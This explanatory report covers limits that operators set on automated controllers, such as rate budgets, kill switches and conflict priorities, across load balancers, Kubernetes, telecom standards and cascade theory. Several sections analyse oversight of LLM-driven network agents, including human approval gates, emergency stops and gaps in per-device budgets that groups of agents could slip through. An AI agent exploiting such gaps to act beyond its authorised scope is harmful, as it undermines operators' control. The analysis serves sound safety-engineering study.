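# Operator-set limits on automated controllers: how they are meant to contain cascading failures and how well they hold

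## What the limits are and what they are meant to stop

Operator-set limits are restrictions that people place on automated controllers, the software and devices that measure the state of a system and act on it without human approval. Network companies use controllers to steer traffic away from broken equipment, electricity companies use them to disconnect damaged lines, and trading firms use them to buy and sell shares. A controller acts faster than a person can follow, and its response to a small fault can make the fault bigger. The limits are meant to prevent that. Some are numbers in a configuration file, such as the largest order a trading program may send, and others are buttons that shut the program off.

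The *operator* is the person or company responsible for running the system and for its controllers' settings. Operators most fear a *cascading failure*, which spreads because each part that fails, or each automatic response to it, makes further failures more likely. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from the company's handbook on keeping large services running, names overload as the most common cause. One group of servers fails, its work moves to the others, and they fail under the extra load. This can take as little as a couple of minutes because the software that redistributes the work reacts quickly.

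### A control loop, step by step

A controller of this kind runs in a *closed control loop*. It measures a state, decides on an action, applies it and measures again, without a person approving each step. The usual division of the loop comes from *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), which splits it into monitoring, analysing, planning and executing, all four using a shared store of knowledge about the system. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) still treats that division as the reference model for automated telecom networks.

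A health checker is about the plainest example. A busy website runs on many servers, and a load balancer shares the incoming requests among them. The health checker looks for broken servers and takes them out of the rotation. Envoy's *Outlier detection*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source traffic manager, sets out the procedure, and Envoy's *Outlier detection (proto)* lists the default settings:

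1. **Monitor.** Envoy counts the errors that come back from each server.
2. **Analyse.** Five errors in a row mark a server as an outlier.
3. **Plan.** Envoy checks whether it may remove another server, and works out for how long: 30 seconds the first time, longer for a server that keeps failing, and normally never more than 300 seconds.
4. **Execute.** The load balancer stops sending requests to that server.

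When the time is up, the server goes back into the rotation and the counting resumes. An operator wants this for a single server with a corrupt disk, because otherwise requests would keep failing until somebody dealt with it.

### How the health checker can cause a cascade

Suppose ten servers share 100 units of load, so each normally carries 10, and each can carry up to 12. If the checker removes one server, the other nine carry about 11.1 each, which is just within their capacity. If it removes two, the remaining eight have to carry 12.5 each, which is more than they can handle.

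The servers slow down and start returning errors. The checker removes one after counting five errors in a row, which leaves seven servers with 14.3 units each. The load rises to 16.7 units each with six servers and 20 with five, and the removals continue until no servers are left. The checker never malfunctions, since every server it removes is returning errors. But it checks each server separately, so it doesn't account for the earlier removals that caused those errors.

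A small shortfall started the cascade. The eight remaining servers could carry 96 units, and the load was 100. Whether the first two servers were broken or the checker misjudged them, the other eight had to carry the full load.

A cascading failure is harder to stop than to start, because the first server to restart receives the full 100 units alone and crashes at once. In Google's example, a service runs well at 10,000 requests a second and begins to crash at 11,000. Cutting the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can stabilise. A limit is therefore much more useful if it acts early.

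### Four kinds of limit

Operators have four main ways of restricting a loop like this one.

| Limit | Definition | Where it acts in the loop | Must a person notice trouble first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | A fixed range or threshold that an action or a measured value may not cross | Analysing, for a measured value; planning, for an action | No |
| Budget | A cap on how many actions, or how much capacity, a controller may use in a given time or at once | Between planning and executing | No |
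| Priority change | An operator's decision about which controller, task or traffic gives way when they conflict | Planning | Only if the operator has not set the order in advance |
| Kill switch | A control that stops a controller or one of its functions at once | Executing, or the whole loop | Usually |

Envoy's threshold of five errors in a row is a **bound** on a measured value, and the 300-second maximum is a bound on an action. Such bounds reduce hasty removals, but they would not have protected the ten servers, because an overloaded server produces far more than five errors in a row.

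A **budget** addresses the problem directly because it counts removals across the whole group. With the rule "remove at most one", the checker can still mark a second server as broken but cannot remove it. Envoy's default cap is 10% of the servers, or one in a group of ten. The drawback is that if the second server really is broken, it keeps receiving its 11.1 units and every one of those requests fails. The other eight carry 11.1 each and stay up, so the site loses about 11% of its requests.

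That calculation assumes the load balancer distributes requests evenly, but many balancers do not. Cui, in *Amazon Builders' Library in Focus #6*, summarises an Amazon engineer's warning about balancers that favour the server with the fewest open requests. A broken server that returns errors instantly always appears idle, so such a balancer sends it more than its share of requests.

Budgets can also limit retries by the program sending requests. A program that gets an error will often try again, which adds load to servers that are already overloaded. If three layers of software each make up to four attempts, one click by a user can cause 64 attempts on the database at the bottom. Google suggests capping retries at, for example, 60 a minute for each running program. Beyond that, the program lets the request fail.

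With a **priority change**, the operator reduces or reorders the work instead of restraining the checker. If 10 of the 100 units are background copying that can wait, dropping them leaves the eight remaining servers with 11.25 units each, which they can manage. Google's chapter recommends dropping work selectively in this way, starting with background synchronisation and leaving people's live sessions until last.

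Priorities also matter between controllers. Belter and Głąbowski describe mobile networks in which one controller raises throughput while another saves energy on the same equipment. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they can make the service worse. Most existing remedies are fixed rules that either suppress one of the conflicting actions or roll settings back without human intervention, but only after performance has dropped.

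The **kill switch** for a health checker turns it off. Google advises doing this temporarily when half the servers are still starting up and the checker is about to kill the other half for being overloaded. In Envoy, the operator can set the chance of removal to zero. Amazon's engineers switched off automatic failover in October 2025, when, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), failing health checks were taking healthy capacity out of service. While the checker is off, servers that really are broken also stay in the rotation.

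Someone also has to realise that the switch needs pulling. Cloudsoft's *Consequences of bad health checks in AWS Application Load Balancer* describes an application whose health check timed out whenever its database was overloaded. The load balancer then removed the application servers, and the site went down for a few minutes. The database recovered, the checks passed, and the cycle began again. The alarm never went off because it was set to page staff only after 15 minutes of downtime, and each cycle was shorter than that.

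All four limits depend on the operator's judgement, or on the software maker's if the operator keeps the defaults. Kephart and Chess warned early on that automation removes many small human errors but greatly magnifies the consequences of any mistake in the goals people give it. An engineer who types 100% instead of 10% for the removal cap could let the checker take every server out of service, whereas wrongly removing a server by hand affects only that one.

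### Two ways for a limit to go wrong

A budget of one removal can become too loose or too strict if the load changes and the setting does not. At 110 units, removing one server leaves nine carrying 12.2 units each, and the cascade starts while the controller is still within its budget. This is a *failure to trip*, in which a limit or protective device does not act when it should. At 60 units, the group could lose two servers and the rest would carry only 7.5 units each, but the budget still keeps a second broken server in service. This is an *unnecessary trip*, in which a limit or protective device acts when it should not.

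The health checker is also a protective device and can fail in the same two ways, by leaving a broken server in service or by removing a healthy one. Tuning it to avoid one error tends to make the other more likely. An operator who requires twenty errors in a row before removing a server will remove fewer healthy servers but leave broken ones in service longer. Cui describes the same tradeoff in deciding what to check. A check that also tests the database will catch more faults, but if the database slows down, every server fails the check at once.

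The word "trip" comes from power engineering, where a protective relay trips a circuit breaker to disconnect a faulty line. Grid engineers call both unnecessary trips and failures to trip *misoperations*. Teafatiller explains in *ReliabilityFirst 2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* that the official North American definition covers any failure of a protection system to operate as intended, including a failure to operate and a delay in operating. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips are by far the largest category in the reported data. This is probably partly because they are easier to detect. Each unnecessary trip disconnects a line and leaves a record, whereas a relay that would fail to trip can go unnoticed until a fault occurs. *NERC MISOPS* also quotes the judgement that misoperations have made most cascading power outages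 worse.

### What happens once a limit is reached

A limit also needs a rule for what the controller does once the limit is reached. It can stop, continue in a simpler way, or hold the last good state.

When the share of available servers in a group falls below Envoy's *panic threshold*, which is half by default, Envoy disregards the health results and sends traffic either to every server or to none, depending on how the operator configures it. Sending traffic to none takes load off struggling servers, but every request fails. Sending it to all of them, which Amazon calls *failing open*, lets some requests succeed and suits a service that keeps partly working when it is in trouble.

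Failing open is reasonable when nearly every server appears broken, because a faulty checker is a likely explanation, and if the servers really are all broken, little is lost by trying them. According to Cui, Amazon's engineers are still wary of it because the load balancer cannot tell those two situations apart.

The threshold matters as much as the choice. In the ten-server example, a 50% threshold still has not acted when five servers are left, each facing 20 units. By default, Amazon's load balancers act even later, failing open only when no healthy server remains. AWS's *Using load balancer target group health thresholds to improve availability* shows how an operator can raise that minimum, either as a fixed number or as a percentage. If a group of ten servers has a fixed minimum of five and a percentage minimum of 30%, the balancer fails open when the sixth server fails its checks,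 because it acts on whichever minimum is crossed first. The servers in the earlier ten-server example would need a minimum of nine.

A system *fails static* when it keeps the last known good state after losing a controller or its data. For example, if the health checker crashes, the load balancer keeps using the most recent list of good servers. Failing open would instead put the doubtful servers back into use. The old list works well at first but goes out of date, because a server that breaks after the crash stays on it.

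Reaching a limit can also prompt the system to call in a person. Cui passes on Amazon's advice to set thresholds at which automation halts before any drastic step and calls in staff. *Building AI-driven closed-loop automation systems*, by Prasad, Behl and colleagues, describes a similar IBM design, in which the software applies a repair only when its confidence is high and otherwise opens a ticket for an engineer.

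### Three sectors and several kinds of evidence

Stopping has different effects in automated trading, power grids and network management. When a trading program stops, it sends no more orders, but its owner still holds whatever it has bought. When a power line trips, its current shifts at once to the neighbouring lines, much as the load shifted in the ten-server example. In network management, halting the controller prevents new changes but leaves earlier ones in place, while halting the equipment it controls shifts the load to other equipment.

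No one kind of evidence can settle how well the limits hold. Written rules record what designers intended, and theory gives the conditions under which a limit should work. Simulations can test those conditions safely, but Kephart and Chess thought it virtually impossible to build a test system as large and complex as a real one, and Google's engineers find it very hard to predict from first principles how a service will fail. Measurements from working systems fill part of that gap. Incident reports fill more of it, but they lean towards failures because a limit that worked seldom gets a report. Audits and drills cover the controls that operators rarely use, and according to Google's chapter, code that nobody runs in normal operation often doesn't work.

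## Written rules for network controllers: what designers specify

Network engineers publish many specifications, both as proposals for new rules and as manuals for widely used software. These documents can show that someone foresaw a danger and set a numerical limit to guard against it, but not whether the limit was well chosen.

### A draft rulebook for AI agents on routers

*Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) gives an unusually detailed set of numbers. Smith and Pai, who both work at the networking company Arrcus, wrote the framework for software agents that repair routers and switches on the advice of a large language model. The agent runs on the router or has direct access to it. It collects measurements, compares them with what it has learned is normal, and sends the model a description of anything odd. The model proposes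 a repair but cannot change the router itself. The agent carries out the repair only after the proposal passes a layer of fixed checks. It then measures again and undoes the change if things have not improved.

The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. No IETF group has adopted it, and it has no official standing. Such drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. This one is dated 25 March 2026 and gives two expiry dates, 29 August and 25 September. Both have passed, and no second version seems to have followed. Smith and Pai write that their rules come from experience with such agents on working networks, but they publish no figures from it, so the draft is best read as what two practitioners thought prudent.

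Its core is a set of budgets:

| What the budget counts | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Repair actions by one agent | 5 an hour | 20 an hour |
| Repair actions on one target, such as a single interface | 3 a day | 5 a day |
| Irreversible actions on one target | 1 a day | 2 a day |
| Questions to the language model | 20 an hour | 60 an hour |
| Attempts at one problem before the agent calls a person | 3 | 5 |

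The hourly and daily limits guard against different faults. If an interface keeps failing and recovering, an agent might reset it every few minutes, and the daily limit stops this after three resets. The hourly limit restricts an agent that is wrong about many things at once. An agent that reaches the hourly limit every hour makes 120 changes a day, and the daily limit lowers that figure only on a router with fewer than 40 targets.

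The agent must count from the timestamps in its log, because a counter in memory would reset at every restart. If it cannot read the log, it must assume it has used up its budget. Operators "SHOULD NOT" exceed the maximums, which in IETF usage is strong advice that someone with a good reason may set aside, whereas "MUST NOT" would have prohibited exceeding them.

The developers write a fixed catalogue of every action the agent can take, and the operator selects an allow list from it. The operator can also keep a block list, which overrides the allow list. The model cannot add to the catalogue because the agent discards any suggestion that is not in it. A few actions are forbidden regardless of the operator's settings, including rewriting routing policy and changing the agent's own rules.

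The agent also has a risk ceiling. Each type of action in the catalogue has a risk label: clearing a counter is low, switching an interface off or on is medium, and changing a routing metric is high. The default ceiling is medium, and for any action above the ceiling, the agent opens a ticket and waits for a person to approve it. Because the label depends only on the type of action, switching an interface is medium risk whether the interface serves a test bench or a city. An operator who wants the city's interface treated differently has to list it as protected, and then the agent cannot act on it at all.

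The draft also sets bounds on the values an agent may enter, but a bound can do little alone. OSPF, a common routing protocol, assigns each link a number called its cost and sends traffic along the route with the lowest total cost. The draft's example allows costs from 1 to 65,534 and requires human approval for 65,535, which has a special meaning in the protocol. This stops the agent from entering 65,535 on its own, but a cost of 65,534 would still push nearly all the traffic off a link wherever a lower-cost route exists. The risk ceiling gives more protection here, because changing a routing metric such as link cost needs a person's approval by default.

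When a link fails, routers briefly exchange updates and work out new paths, a process called *convergence*. Measurements look alarming during this time even though the network is repairing itself, and a well-meant change can make the instability worse. The draft therefore forbids repairs during convergence. The agent recognises convergence by two or more critical routing alarms in the same round of measurements, such as a lost connection to a neighbouring router and a burst of route recalculation. This bound on a measured value will stop the agent when two unrelated faults occur in one round, even though nothing is converging, and will leave it free to act during convergence if two related alarms fall in successive rounds.

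People can intervene in four ways. An emergency stop shuts the agent down, and a pause halts its repairs but leaves monitoring and alarms running. An operator can also load new settings while the agent runs, such as a tighter budget, or reset its baseline for normal conditions after a planned change. Only the stop and the pause are kill switches. Each of the four must keep working if another breaks, and the agent may not delay a stop or ask for confirmation. The ban on touching the router's management interfaces helps keep all four available, because an operator who has lost access to the router may be unable to use any of them.

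If the agent cannot notify a human by any channel, or loses contact with the language model, it makes no repairs and only monitors. If it cannot write to its log, it also stops looking for faults. An agent on a router that has lost its outside connections will therefore leave the router in its last state, which makes the agent useless in some of the worst outages. Being able to send a notification also doesn't guarantee that a human will see it, because the channels are things like system logs, email and ticketing software, and a ticket can arrive in a queue that nobody is watching.

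### The argument for doing nothing

Most of these rules rest on a judgement about which mistake is worse. Smith and Pai hold that a wrong repair generally does more harm than a missed one, because it adds new trouble rather than prolonging the existing trouble until a person arrives. An unsure agent therefore does nothing and calls for help. They offer no measurements in support, and simple arithmetic suggests that the conclusion depends heavily on how fast the agent can undo its mistakes.

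Suppose a network loses 10 units of traffic a minute to a fault, and an engineer needs 30 minutes to deal with it. Waiting for the engineer loses 300 units, all of which a correct repair by the agent would save. A wrong repair loses a further 10 units a minute. If it stays in place for the full 30 minutes, it adds another 300 units to the loss, so the agent should act only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. But the draft also requires the agent to save the old state, check the result and reverse a change that did not help. If that takes two minutes, a wrong repair adds only 20 units, and the agent should act whenever its chance of being right is above about 6%. The draft's rollback rule therefore weakens its case for inaction when a fault is confined to one router.

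Caution makes much more sense if harm can spread, because restoring a setting does not restart the servers that crashed in the meantime. If one wrong repair in 20 sets off an outage that does 30,000 units of harm, the average wrong repair does about 1,520 units, and the agent should act only if it is at least 84% sure. The risk of rare cascades is a better reason for inaction than the one the draft gives.

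Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, engineers at Huawei, Cisco, China Mobile and Telefonica, take the opposing view in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, another individual Internet-Draft, from July 2026. They think that always passing problems to a human is usually impractical because the data comes in too fast and in too great a volume. If they are right, the 30 minutes in the example is optimistic. A network full of cautious agents could also send its engineers more tickets than they can handle, which would make every wait longer and inaction more harmful.

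Wu and colleagues also argue that fixed rules cannot reliably constrain an agent whose reasoning varies from one run to the next. This objection is fair for filters that inspect what an agent reads and writes, but weaker for a cap of five actions an hour, which holds however the agent arrived at them. Their more serious objection is that agents in a group can each follow their own plan correctly and still wreck the network through their combined actions.

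### One budget for each router

Smith and Pai's limits offer little defence against that. Each agent has its own budget and may change only its own device. A network of 500 routers therefore has 500 budgets, and the agents may together make 2,500 changes an hour at the default setting, or 10,000 at the maximum, without any agent exceeding its limit.

The agents also do not have to spread the changes over the hour. They would probably run the same software and consult the same language model, so one faulty update or mistaken diagnosis could reach all of them, and the first 500 changes might then come within a minute. Engineers call this a *shared threshold*, meaning that many devices have the same limit setting, so one disturbance can trigger them all together. The draft limits each action to a single target, which prevents one agent from resetting ten connections with one command, but 500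 agents could still reset one connection each.

The convergence rule helps somewhat, because once the resets disturb the routing, other agents detect the alarms and hold back. But agents that act in the same round of measurements all act before any of them can detect the result. Afterwards they may all hold back, and then every repair on the network waits for a person, including the ones that would have been safe.

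The obvious remedy is to count changes across the whole network, as Google does with fleet-wide rate limits. The draft includes no such count, and it excludes AI systems that work only from a central management station, where a count would be easiest to keep. However, every agent would depend on a shared counter. If agents treated an unreadable counter as an exhausted budget, as the draft recommends, losing the counter would halt repairs everywhere. The kill switches also work per device. The draft describes how to stop one agent, but an operator with 500 agents must work out how to stop them all.

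### A budget that counts across machines

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software on groups of machines, has a budget of this wider kind. *Nodes*, a page of its official manual, describes the budget. A controller checks each machine, or *node*, every five seconds. When a node becomes unreachable, the controller waits five minutes by default and then begins *evicting* the node's *pods*, the packages its programs run in, so that replacements can start elsewhere.

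As with the health checker, the danger is that the work of every node that looks dead moves to the nodes that remain. The controller may also be mistaken, because a broken connection to the nodes makes healthy machines look dead. Kubernetes therefore slows evictions when a large part of the system seems to have failed. It normally evicts pods from at most one node every ten seconds. If at least 55% of the nodes in a zone look unhealthy, the limit falls to one node every 100 seconds. A zone is a part of a cloud provider's equipment that is supposed to fail separately from the rest. It is one kind of *failure domain*, a group of components that can fail together because they share power, software or control.

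If 60 nodes become unreachable in a single-zone cluster of 100, the normal rate would empty all 60 in the ten minutes after the five-minute wait. The reduced rate empties six in that time and takes 100 minutes to empty them all. If each node had been carrying one unit of work, the 40 healthy nodes would each carry 2.5 units after ten minutes at the normal rate, but only 1.15 at the reduced rate. Engineers would still have 90 minutes to find the broken cable before the last node is emptied.

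The slowdown is there because moving pods on a large scale may overload the cluster, as Huawei Cloud's *Unhealthy AZ Threshold* warns. That page documents the same setting in a commercial version of Kubernetes. Users would lose the service even if no machines crashed, because many of the displaced pods would have nowhere to run. Kubernetes does not place a pod on a node when existing pods have already requested all of its resources.

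If the 60 nodes really are dead, slowing down means that the pods from 54 of them still have no replacements after ten minutes, even if the remaining machines have room for more. The designers have accepted unnecessary slowdowns like this one to protect against a mass migration.

That protection starts abruptly at 55%. If 54 of the 100 nodes become unreachable, the normal rate applies and Kubernetes empties all of them in nine minutes, leaving the other 46 with about 2.2 units each. If 55 become unreachable, the job takes about 92 minutes, so the slightly smaller failure moves far more work in the first ten minutes. Even much smaller failures could overload the cluster. If each node can carry 1.2 units, the cluster can absorb the loss of only 16 nodes, and at the normal rate Kubernetes passes that point in under three minutes. The 55% threshold works well enough as a sign that the controller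 may have lost contact with the cluster, but it is a poor guide to how much work the healthy nodes can take. To account for that, an operator would need to set the threshold according to spare capacity.

Kubernetes makes exceptions at the extremes:

- In a cluster of 50 nodes or fewer, it stops evicting when the 55% threshold is reached.
- If every node in one zone looks unhealthy and other zones are working, it returns to the normal rate, because the point of having several zones is to shift work out of a dead one.
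- If every node in every zone looks unhealthy, it evicts nothing and assumes that its own connection is at fault.

Oddly, under these rules, when the last of a zone's 100 nodes drops out, evictions become ten times faster if the cluster has several zones but stop if it has only one. Both rules are defensible as guesses about what has probably happened, but the controller cannot check the guess. If some nodes reappear after a total loss of contact, it resumes evicting pods from those still missing.

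An operator may not get the published default. The usual cut-off for a small cluster is 50 nodes, but AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* gives it as 100,000 in Amazon's managed service, and customers cannot change it. Under that setting, the case of 60 nodes out of 100 leads to no evictions. Huawei's customers can adjust the 55% threshold. Anyone who wants to know what would happen in an outage has to look up the settings of the service they run.

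### Which controller gives way

A budget limits a single controller. When two controllers' actions conflict, someone must already have decided which takes priority, and telephone network standards bodies have given this considerable attention.

*Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation* (2021), a specification from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), allows one control loop to manage another. The managing loop *delegates* a goal within stated limits, and the managed loop *escalates* any problem it cannot solve within them. Loops of equal rank need a coordinator, which checks their plans for conflicts before execution and chooses among the plans. After execution, the coordinator can enable or disable actions and assess their effects.

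ETSI also offers a less drastic option than the kill switch. A loop can have *pause points*, at which an authorised outsider may hold it. For example, a pause between deciding and executing would give an engineer a chance to reject the plan. The specification assumes that people will continue to set goals and approve or refuse actions while operators gradually give the loops more freedom. ETSI's short summary of the specification adds that rules and policies can define the conditions under which a loop may act alone.

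ETSI uses "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations. Its list of general requirements obliges loops to log what they do. It only recommends that the framework help to avoid conflicts between loops and limit the damage from them, and that it allow control of a loop while it is running. A supplier can therefore meet every obligation on that list with loops that log their actions but conflict with each other and cannot be paused.

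ETSI excludes loops that run entirely inside the equipment they manage, which puts an agent running on a router at the edge of its scope or outside it. Smith and Pai exclude systems that never interact with the device directly. An operator who runs both kinds will find little in either document on how to resolve conflicts between them.

The equivalent rules in mobile networks are newer. Slides from 3GPP (2025), the partnership that writes the mobile standards, mention a "disallowed list" that limits what a control loop may execute, much like Smith and Pai's block list. The slides also list conflict management and coordination between loops among the additions in a later release. Nokia and Samsung's *Pseudo-CR on Rapporteur cleanup and corrections* (2025) shows that the specification for those additions was still an early draft in August 2025.

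Conflicts between control programs are most concrete in O-RAN, an industry effort to let operators combine radio equipment and software from different suppliers. Small programs called *xApps* run side by side on a shared controller and adjust the radio network in near real time. Two xApps may come from companies that have never tested their products together. Adamczyk (2023), in *Challenges for conflict mitigation in O-RAN's RAN Intelligent Controllers*, says conflicts between xApps, such as the one between performance and power saving, are hard to manage because coordination and standardisation are lacking.

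O-RAN engineers distinguish conflicts by how easily software can detect them. In a *direct* conflict, two xApps request different values for the same setting. In an *indirect* conflict, they change different settings that affect the same result, so comparing settings doesn't reveal the conflict. The O-RAN Software Community, which develops open-source software for these networks, has described a conflict manager for direct conflicts. Before an xApp acts, it sends the manager a request for guidance, and the manager tries to align the requests so that they don't interfere. The scheme depends on every supplier writing xApps that send these requests.

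Belter and Głąbowski argue that checking actions one at a time cannot solve this, because each approval depends on conditions that another controller may change. For example, two parallel links can each carry 100 units of traffic, and together they are carrying 90. An energy controller proposes to switch one of them off, and the check passes because the other link can carry all 90. At the same moment, a traffic controller proposes to move 40 more units onto the pair, and that check passes because the pair can carry 200. Both actions go ahead, leaving 130 units of traffic for a link that can carry 100. Neither controller broke a rule, and a conflict manager that compared settings would have missed the problem because the two requests named different ones.

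A fixed priority could prevent this. If traffic always outranks energy saving, the second link stays on. But somebody has to recognise that the two actions conflict before any ranking can apply, and the usual ranking may be wrong in an emergency. During a power cut, when the equipment is running on batteries, saving energy may matter more than carrying all the traffic. Operators therefore need to be able to change the priorities after setting them.

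Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each approval and continuing to check them. The approval to switch off the link would carry the condition that total traffic stays below 100 units. The traffic controller's request would violate that condition, and the system would have to resolve the conflict before both actions could proceed. These checks would also identify approvals that were no longer valid because conditions had changed between the decision and its execution. They distinguish this from testing an action on a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the network, which can predict what the action would probably do but not whether it should go ahead under present conditions.

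The list of assumptions is the weak point, because a person or program has to record that the energy controller's decision depends on the traffic controller's, and such dependencies may be hidden in controllers that learn from data. Checking also takes time, which matters if a radio controller works in milliseconds. Belter and Głąbowski offer an initial architecture and a formal model, and list experimental evaluation among the open problems.

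### Matching the limits to the controller's authority

An agent that can only read measurements needs fewer limits than one that can reconfigure a router. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI agents in network and computer operations, offer a definition that ties the two together. They describe an *autonomy rung*, one step on a ladder of increasing authority, by three things:

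**A*ₖ* = (permitted read tools, permitted write tools, mandatory gates)**

The survey distinguishes four rungs, numbered by *k*. The first is a read-only assistant, and the second is an analyst that also runs diagnostic tools. The third is a planner that may carry out a limited set of approved changes, and the fourth is a closed-loop controller that acts continuously within a narrow range. Read tools fetch information, and write tools change something. Gates are checks that the agent cannot bypass, such as a policy test, a person's approval, or a trial on a small part of the network with a plan for undoing it.

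The definition is based on what the surrounding system permits, not on the agent's ability. The agent in Smith and Pai's draft is therefore on different rungs for different actions. It can reset a connection without approval, which puts it on the top rung. By default, it needs a person's approval to change a routing metric, which puts it one rung lower. If it loses its connection to the language model, it keeps its read tools but loses its write tools, and moves to the lower half of the ladder.

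Bilal and colleagues expand the definition into what they call an *operational assurance contract*, which also specifies the evidence an agent must gather before acting, its duties for rollout, rollback and record-keeping, and its budgets. Some budgets are simple totals for time or tool use. Another limits risk by requiring the probability that a change breaks a rule to stay below a chosen figure. This cap is much harder to enforce than a limit of five actions an hour, because someone has to estimate the probability over a declared set of incidents, using a check that is independent of the agent rather than a figure the language model supplies about itself.

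The survey's formula for scoring a change takes a different approach from Smith and Pai's three labels:

**Risk = α × impact + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)**

Impact is roughly how much of the network the change could affect, novelty is its distance from changes known to be safe, and test coverage is how well the available tests exercise the parts it touches. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ. Because the formula scores each change individually, a change to an interface that serves a city would score as riskier than the same change on a test bench. However, all three quantities have to be measured, and a wrong estimate of impact could let a dangerous change through, whereas a crude label at least gives the same result every time.

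Gates have limits that scoring cannot remove. Bilal and colleagues point out that a sound gate guarantees only the properties it checks, based on the network state available to it. It can pass a harmful change if its data is out of date or the relevant property was left out. The actions on the two links in the earlier example would pass any gate that checked one action at a time. Checking the final state is not enough either, because routers do not all switch to a new configuration at the same instant, and a change with a good end state can send traffic in circles while it is half complete.

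Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, reject the ladder, arguing that the amount of automation is a poor guide to whether a system can be trusted to change a network. They instead describe systems along five dimensions. One, which they call control delegation, is whether a system's output is only advice, needs approval, or takes effect automatically within an authorised scope. A system may score high on control delegation but low on another dimension, such as how well it understands the network, and a single ladder would hide the mismatch.

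The two surveys and Smith and Pai's draft agree, though, that the part of the system that proposes a change should be separate from the part that allows and executes it. Their agreement shows where professional opinion has settled, but it is weaker evidence that the design works, because there is less evidence for agents with more authority. Bilal and colleagues' literature review found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for those that change configurations or run closed loops. They present their own contract as a proposed template and do not assume that every part has been tested at every level of authority.

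## Theory: when a limit should contain a cascade and when it should not

A cap such as five repairs an hour contains a cascade only if it interrupts the process by which one failure leads to the next. Mathematical models of cascades give conditions a limit must meet, and an operator can check several of these conditions with simple arithmetic.

### How many failures each failure causes

The simplest model of a cascade is a *branching process*. Each failure causes some number of further failures, each of those may cause more, and the cascade ends when a generation of failures causes no more. *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure with Data from a Simulation* (Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki, 2010) applied this model to power lines. The key quantity is *r*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes.

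If r is below 1, a single failure leads on average to r failures in the next generation, r² in the one after that, and so on. The expected total is

**1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)**

A limit that blocks roughly one in six follow-on failures lowers r from 0.95 to 0.80, which cuts the expected total by three-quarters, from 20 failures to 5.

Totals vary widely around these averages. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of random events, then at r = 0.95 about 39% of initial failures cause nothing more, and the standard deviation of the total is 87. At r = 0.80 the figures are 45% and 10. Lowering r helps mostly by reducing the rare long cascades, so an operator who watches only ordinary days will hardly notice the benefit.

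If r is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value and a cascade can continue until every component has failed. Dobson and colleagues therefore stop the process at a maximum number of failures. Many cascades still die out early. At r = 1.2, about 69% do so under the Poisson assumption, so an operator could see several harmless disturbances before one that takes down everything.

*Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) estimated r from a utility's outage records, and *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages From Utility Data* (Dobson, 2012) used the model to predict the total number of outages from the initial number. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) reports a measured r of 0.28, which implies a total of about 1.4 outages for each initial one. Blocking one in six follow-on failures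 would lower that total only to about 1.3, so the same limit helps far less when r is small. But even at 0.28, cascading made events with more than five outages about ten times as likely.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes r is constant. In the earlier example of ten servers, the first removal causes no further failures and the second causes eight. Wherever the surviving parts share the load, each failure leaves them with less spare capacity, so r rises as the cascade continues. *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) relaxes a related assumption, that a failed part's load spreads evenly over the others, and still yields a branching process. A limit of one removal works for the ten servers because it stops the checker while r is still zero.

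### Shutting parts down on purpose

An operator can also lower r by taking load off the system, even if that means switching off working parts. Motter (2004), in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, tested this on simulated networks of 5,000 nodes, where a few hubs had far more connections than the rest. At each step, every node sends one packet to every other node by the shortest route. A node's load is the number of packets that pass through it, and the node fails if its load exceeds its capacity, which Motter set at a fixed multiple of its starting load.

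Motter removed the five busiest nodes from a network whose capacities were 50% above the starting loads. After the resulting cascade, the largest connected piece contained only about 6% of the original nodes. It contained about 60% when he also shut down a suitable number of the least-loaded nodes after the first failures but before the overload could spread. A node at the edge of the network sends and receives packets over long routes but relays few for other nodes, so removing it takes more load off the middle than it adds.

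Shutting down an intermediate share of the nodes works best. The cascade continues if the operator shuts down too few, and above 40% the shutdowns themselves account for almost all the damage. Cutting links whose load had jumped also worked, raising the surviving share sixfold even without tuning.

Motter calls the method costless because it needs no new equipment, but everyone attached to a node that the operator shuts down loses service. The method is a drastic form of the priority change that dropped background copying to save the eight servers. It also requires the operator to know the load on every node and to act before the first overload, so in practice the operator has to decide in advance the order in which to shut nodes down.

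The choice of what to drop would not apply directly to a power grid, because electricity does not travel by the shortest route. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) adds that the graph along which outages spread differs from the grid's physical layout. An operator who ranked lines by their position on the map could shut down the wrong ones.

### How fewer small blackouts can mean more large ones

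Motter's model covers a single cascade. In *Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems*, Carreras, Lynch, Newman and Dobson (2003) simulated a grid over many years of growth. Demand rises slowly and uses up spare capacity, while engineers strengthen the lines that overload in blackouts. These two processes keep the grid close to the point where large blackouts become possible.

They then added a protective measure that kept overloaded lines from failing until the number of overloaded lines passed a set minimum. This represents operators who can handle a few overloads but not many. Small blackouts became rarer, but large ones became more frequent. The small blackouts had been prompting the upgrades, and with fewer upgrades, rising demand brought many lines near their limits at the same time.

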